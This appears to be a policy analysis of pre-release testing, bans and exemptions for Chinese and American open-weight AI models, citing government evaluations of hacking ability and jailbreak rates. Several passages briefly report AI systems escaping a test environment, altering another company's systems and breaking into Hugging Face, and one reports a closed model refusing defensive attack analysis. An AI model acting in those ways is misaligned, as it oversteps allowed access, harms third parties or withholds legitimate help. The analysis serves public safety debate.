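The concern about influence is that free weights bring paying customers later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the approach to Huawei's in telecoms, where cheap equipment left buyers dependent on the supplier. The House committees make the same comparison and note that Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. They expect that replacing an AI model could take a company months of work.

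A downloaded model creates less dependence than a phone network, because its owner can keep running it without the supplier's help. It is also harder to cut off than a closed model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5, for example, when it went offline in June. But owners of downloaded models still depend on the supplier for future versions. New Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

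Models' answers can also reflect political influence. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English. An American company using the model in English would therefore see far fewer such answers than someone using it in Chinese.

### CAISI's evaluations

When a foreign developer gives no notice, a government can still test the model once it is available. CAISI has done this repeatedly since President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

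| Model | Results published | Ability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at release; modest gain on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavily censored in Chinese |
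| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | Cheaper than a comparable US model on 5 of 7 tests |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model at release | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind the best US models at hacking, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Safeguards did not stop offensive hacking |

Buyers can use the evaluations to check developers' figures. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, which DeepSeek could not have trained for.

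The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also show how quickly a government can respond. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, and released its findings nine days later. It was quicker with Kimi K3 because Moonshot launched the model as a service on July 16, 11 days before publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before the weights.

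In that joint test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. It did not achieve the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

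Four days later, Moonshot published the weights as planned. The institutes had given defenders a warning, but they had no authority over the release.

GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest model, worried officials more. The House committees wrote that NIST had identified it as the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. They also wrote that an American developer had found it comparable at building exploits to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An evaluation published after the weights can help companies decide which software to patch first, but a review before release might have given them two or more extra weeks to patch it.

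### Limits on buying and using Chinese models

The strictest American restrictions apply to the government's own purchases. Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 bars Defense Department systems from using AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the section also covers AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and binds contractors. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case, including for scientific research.

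Two proposals would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate provision for the 2027 defense act that names ten Chinese developers and covers "derivative models" (models substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation or merging). The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on October 1, would bar every federal agency from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Both were still proposals in mid-October, and there was no general ban on commercial use of Chinese models.

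Modified models are the hard cases. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, but supplied about three-quarters of the total computing itself. A court could reasonably rule either way on whether such a model is "substantially derived" from the Chinese original. The Atlantic Council raises similar questions about an American company running a Chinese model on local servers and about a derivative hosted in Europe.

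Officials considered broader measures in 2025 and dropped them. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), one measure would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Another would have put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies. Both ideas returned after Kimi K3 came out. An American host might find the liability condition nearly as hard to accept as a ban, because inspecting a model's weights can't rule out a hidden fault.

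After Kimi K3's release, 179 AI companies wrote to the administration opposing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic did not sign, though it also opposes a blanket ban on open weights. It wants the government to act instead against Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models.

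### Whether a ban could work after publication

MacCarthy argues that a government can enforce a ban on a dangerous open-weight model. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Illegal copies would survive, but MacCarthy expects few ordinary companies to use them. He compares the ban to gun laws, which reduce harm without disarming every criminal. He accepts that American law would not reach servers and customers abroad.

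The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposite view. He writes that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers, but attackers elsewhere would still download the model.

Peng's timing is realistic. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. Downloading them would take about 19 minutes on a 10-gigabit connection or three hours on a 1-gigabit one. One person who downloads them before the ban can share copies through a file-sharing network, as Mistral did with its own model.

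Running Kimi K3 is harder than copying it. It would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights at that size. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost $36 an hour, far less than buying them, so most attackers would prefer to rent. Cloud companies therefore have some power to enforce a ban, but only if they check what their customers run, and an attacker can rent from a company in another country. This control doesn't extend to smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which takes up about 59 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one chip.

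MacCarthy's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to businesses, while Peng's is more convincing when applied to determined attackers. A ban on hosting could keep a foreign model out of most American products, which would protect domestic developers' market and honest users' data. It would do much less to prevent the disasters that pre-release testing is mainly meant to address. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the fall of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have stopped an attacker who already had the weights and worked from abroad.

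A ban would also take tools away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to analyze the attack. The model refused because the requests looked like hacking, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead.

### China's own rules

Before a company can offer a model to the public in China, it must submit the model to the Cyberspace Administration of China for approval and show that it meets the country's content controls, according to Just Security's article. These controls mainly cover political content, so a model can be approved without anyone testing whether it helps with cyberattacks.

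China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China and excludes developers that offer none. Uploading weights for people abroad to download therefore appears to fall outside it. Large Chinese developers usually run a service in China too, so their models are screened under the regulation anyway, but the screening doesn't determine whether they may publish the weights.

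The Chinese government could stop developers from releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a tension that Beijing hasn't resolved, not a promise to keep weights open.

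Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because people in China can't easily reach a large audience online without identifying themselves. A cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might change it. Chinese officials may also feel they have time, because the best Chinese models trail American ones by around six months and they can expect American companies to run into new dangers first. The officials might then require safer training data or stronger refusals without banning open weights.

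Companies may close their models for their own reasons. In 2026 Alibaba released the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster attributes mainly to the company's interest in selling cloud services. Alibaba returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 but asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot had done. An American policy that assumes Chinese companies will always release the weights of their best models could therefore become outdated without any change in Chinese law.

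### Testing on both sides

If Chinese and American developers had to complete similar tests before publishing weights, the substitution argument would be much weaker, because Chinese developers would not release an equally capable model while an American one was under review. Companies in other countries could still offer substitutes, but few of them have published models near the frontier.

The simplest way to apply testing rules to models from other countries is to make testing a condition of selling in a market. Just Security's article proposes that the United States apply the same safety tests to every capable model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, and points out that China already screens American models. MacCarthy adds that such a condition would give the US government something to bargain with. Until recently, exclusion from the American market would have mattered little to a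 developer that gave its model away, but a company that wants a share of American hosts' revenue now has more to lose.

The two governments would gain little by accepting each other's existing tests, since one checks for political content and the other mainly for hacking ability. They would need to agree on a short list of risks to test for, perhaps only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They would also need to agree on how much notice developers must give before publication. A period of 10 to 14 days would be close to the time Moonshot and Z.ai left between launching Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and publishing their weights. Checking that a developer had submitted its final model would be harder, though testers could compare their results with those from the published version.

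Just Security's article suggests creating a neutral international agency whose test results every government would accept, and raising the idea at US-China talks planned for September 2026. No publicly known agreement commits either country to such an agency or to testing models before their weights are published.

Allied governments have made more progress, mostly on testing methods. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and NIST reports that an international network of government testing bodies has published a list of agreed practices for AI evaluation. The network began in 2024 without China. Its practices could make it easier for one country to trust another's results, but they don't require any developer to delay a release.

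## Exempting open-weight models

A government can avoid burdening open-weight models with a testing rule by exempting them. The EU and the United States have each done this in part, but for different models. The EU's exemption covers models well below the frontier, but not those subject to its testing duties. The US exemption mattered only for frontier models, since the US framework doesn't cover weaker ones.

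### What each exemption covers

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most providers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build the model into products. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these two requirements, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

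To qualify, a developer must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a license doesn't count if it bars commercial use or restricts companies with very large numbers of users. The Llama 3.2 license would therefore not qualify, because it has a 700-million-user limit.

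A model with systemic risk loses the exemption completely. The Act requires safety evaluations only for those models, so the exemption reduces open-weight developers' paperwork but does not excuse them from any safety evaluation.

The American exemption comes from the unpublished framework of August 2026, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention open weights. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the policy, and Axios' sources gave the same account. The exemption may not have spared any American developer a review at first, because no American open-weight model was known to match the best closed models at hacking.

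The exemption is also hard to apply before release, when no model's weights are public yet. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before it published the weights. If an American company did the same, its model would still be closed at launch, so officials would have to decide whether to exempt it based on the company's stated plans, which can change.

### The reported change of August 12

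Officials never presented the exemption as permanent. In mid-July, a senior official signaled that the administration might still act on China-related concerns about open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). The Daily Signal reported that on August 4, at the meeting where companies learned of the exemption, officials said they were already considering adding open-weight models. On August 5, Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

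On August 12, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing the change. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), the framework would include open models once they reached frontier-level capability. Less capable open models would stay outside it, as less capable closed models already do.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that officials made the reported change. The framework is still secret, and the only publicly known version is dated July 31, before the change. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, and there are no reports that officials reviewed the model first.

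The White House Accord of September 29 applies to companies rather than models, so the question of exempting open-weight models does not arise. Meta and Nvidia both joined. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration was considering making the commitments legally binding. If it did, both companies would face audits whether or not they published weights.

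### What the industry campaign asked for

The companies that campaigned for open weights in July were mainly opposing the proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition letter of July 24 (Fortune, 2026). The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" but doesn't ask for an exemption from testing. It lists rigorous evaluation and red-teaming among the benefits of openness.

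The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, also asked the US government not to block Chinese open-weight models. In a commentary for the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Tang (2026) argues that limits would strengthen the largest American AI companies and weaken their incentive to cut prices.

MacCarthy thinks the two campaigns helped bring about the exemption. The timing fits, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the August meeting. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may also have wanted American companies to build more open models. It quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as being "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

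#### Competition and research

The letter's signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. A start-up can build on a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. In a related argument against strict rules, former White House AI adviser David Sacks claims that Anthropic wants regulation that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models (Fortune, 2026).

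The signatories also say that published weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They add that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

These are good reasons not to ban open weights, but weaker reasons to skip a short review. A review that finds no problems and ends before the developer's other launch work does not delay competitors' or researchers' access to the model. The arguments are stronger if the review leads the developer to keep the weights private.

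#### An American alternative

Supporters also want American models to replace Chinese ones. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, expect the models developers use as a base to become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticized American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". His criticism came on August 10, six days after companies learned that open models were exempt.

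An exemption can keep a review from putting American open-weight models at a disadvantage, but it gives them no advantage over Chinese ones, whose developers were unlikely to volunteer for review anyway. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser quoted by Axios, thinks the exemption could boost Chinese open-source companies. Any boost would come mainly at the expense of closed American models, because American open-weight developers get the same exemption.

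Funding may help open-weight models more than an exemption would. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China open their recommendations with a section called "Build the American Alternative". The July letter also calls for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

#### Duties that don't fit

Parts of the framework make less sense for a model whose weights will soon be public. Secure storage and access logs can prevent an early leak, but they have no purpose after publication. Tech Brew notes that users can remove a published model's safeguards, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless".

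That objection is weaker against a review of capabilities than against one of safeguards. The White House order directs agencies to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which remain after someone removes its refusals. The order is also meant to give trusted partners early access so they can strengthen their defenses. Early access matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't restrict access later if defenders need more time.

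The companies on both sides have money at stake. Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes a split between infrastructure companies, which gain when more people run models, and frontier developers, whose profit margins could shrink if AI became a commodity. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter too, so the split doesn't explain every company's position.

### Why publishing weights doesn't make a model safer

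MacCarthy agrees that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". He argues that a model's ordinary use carries foreseeable risks whether or not its developer makes the separate business decision to publish the weights, so any reason for reviewing a closed model also applies to an open one.

His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. The closed version 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no sense in excusing the newer model from the tests its predecessor would face just because more people could run it. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

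MacCarthy's response to removable safeguards is less convincing. He points out that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning, or get around them by distilling the model into another one. But a closed developer can refuse to sell fine-tuning, and distillation usually produces a weaker copy. He also cites a demonstration in which a Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, answered a question about making poliovirus. This shows that the refusals were gone, but the answer added to the danger only if it was correct and went beyond what textbooks already explain.

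His argument is stronger on the decision to publish, because publication makes a missed danger harder to correct. An exemption also rewards the wrong choice in borderline cases. A company worried about what a review might find could avoid the review by announcing that it would publish the weights, the one form of release it can't reverse.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie. He sees the lack of a predictable process set out in law as the deeper problem, and adding open models to a secret framework would not solve it.

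### Anthropic's position

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and some people accused it of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

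Amodei considers open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones. But he argues that barring American businesses from using them would not address the risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries more that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish it. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

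He wants testing to be mandatory before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten China too.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control, but rejects its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense could take years. He wants testing to settle such questions, including whether open models are riskier at all.

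Tests of what a model can do can't fully show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because that also depends on how quickly people patch software or make vaccines. The statement also leaves open what would happen to an open-weight model that failed. If the developer had to withhold the weights until the model passed, Amodei's proposal would amount to prior approval for the most capable models. It would still be far narrower than a ban, and the exemption for less capable models addresses much of Sacks's charge. But a well-funded newcomer such as Reflection could find the testing harder to manage than Anthropic would.

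### Whether buyers prefer reviewed models

An exemption could hurt open-weight developers if customers treat a government review as a mark of quality. Nolan reported in August that some people in the industry feared customers would turn to "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model or what a review would mean for them. In the September 9 coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies warned that keeping the framework secret from all but the largest companies could entrench the use of those companies' models.

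Even a small preference for reviewed models can outweigh the benefit of an exemption. Suppose an exemption saves a developer from a nine-day delay, and the model would otherwise sell evenly over a year. The developer gains about 2.5 percent of the model's revenue. If more than 2.5 percent of sales would have gone to customers who insist on a reviewed model, the developer loses more than it gains, not counting the money it saves by skipping the review.

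PYMNTS reported that the gap in coverage had started to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing AI suppliers. That is plausible, because banks have to justify their choice of suppliers to regulators. But no public sales figures or procurement records show that customers have switched to a model because the government reviewed it.

The evidence on purchasing suggests that buyers have other motives. The House committees found that users chose Chinese models for their cost, performance and freedom to customize. CAISI published poor security results for DeepSeek's models in September 2025, yet a DeepSeek model was among the four most used on OpenRouter in one week of June 2026. Banks and hospitals might behave differently from OpenRouter's price-conscious customers.

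Buyers also can't favor reviewed models unless they know which models were reviewed, and the government hasn't published a list. Any effect so far would have to come from companies advertising their reviews or from buyers assuming that the big closed models had passed a review.

Government purchasing could change this quickly. TechTarget notes that the review may not be voluntary in practice for suppliers that want federal contracts. OpenAI's June proposal would go further and bar agencies from using frontier systems without a recognized evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the plan doesn't spell out the prerequisites for this rule. If agencies could buy only evaluated systems and open-weight developers had no way to get an evaluation, the exemption would shut those developers out of the federal market.

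### Alternatives to a full exemption

Four other approaches can be compared using one imaginary model. An American start-up with an annual AI budget of $500 million is about to publish the weights of a model that is better at hacking than any downloadable model, but slightly behind the best closed models. The start-up has 35 days of launch work left. A full review takes 30 days, and the start-up's share of the work, including tests of modified versions, costs $4 million, or 0.8 percent of its annual AI budget.

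| Approach | Weights published if no problem is found | Testing cost to the start-up | If the model is too dangerous to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Day 35 | None required | Only the start-up's own tests can catch it |
| Capability threshold for all models | Day 35 | $4 million | Reviewers can warn the start-up by day 30 |
| Optional review | Day 35 | $4 million, or nothing if it declines | Reviewers can warn the start-up only if it volunteered |
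| Publicly funded testing | Day 35, or later if there is a queue | None | Reviewers can warn the start-up by day 30, or later if there is a queue |
| Closed service for 14 days before publication | Day 49 | None required, but it must pay for hosting | The start-up can withdraw the service if someone finds the danger by day 49 |

#### A capability threshold

Amodei supports a capability threshold, and officials were reportedly planning one in August. It would exempt Ai2 and most other small developers, regardless of how they release their models. But if the threshold were set at the level of the best closed models, the start-up's model would fall just below it and escape review, even though publishing that model would give attackers something new. A threshold for open-weight models should therefore also cover any model that is clearly more dangerous than those already available to download.

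#### Optional review

Letting open-weight developers volunteer for review would be the easiest change. The June order already invites developers to ask whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model, and doesn't limit this to closed models. Officials would only have to confirm that open-weight developers can take part and let them tell customers that they did. This would help developers whose customers want a review, but developers that expect bad results could choose not to take part.

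#### Publicly funded testing

If the government paid for testing, developers would still have to wait for it. At $4 million each, three such reviews a year would leave $3 million of CAISI's $15 million budget for everything else. The government has good reason to pay when a developer gives its model away, because the public gets much of the benefit of both the model and the test. Common testing methods would also let the same budget cover more reviews. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government standardize testing and auditing while allowing the methods to vary with a model's capabilities and uses.

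#### Staged release

A closed period before publication gives defenders time to prepare, as Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 did. It also makes the start-up the model's only seller for 14 days, which could repay some of its costs. But if testers need 30 days on average to find a serious flaw, they have only a 37 percent chance of finding it in 14. A developer without its own servers would also have to pay another company to host the model.

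The start-up could combine these approaches. Suppose the government pays the full cost of a 30-day review because the model is more capable than any other downloadable one, and trusted partners then get 14 days with it before publication. The weights would come out on day 44, nine days late.
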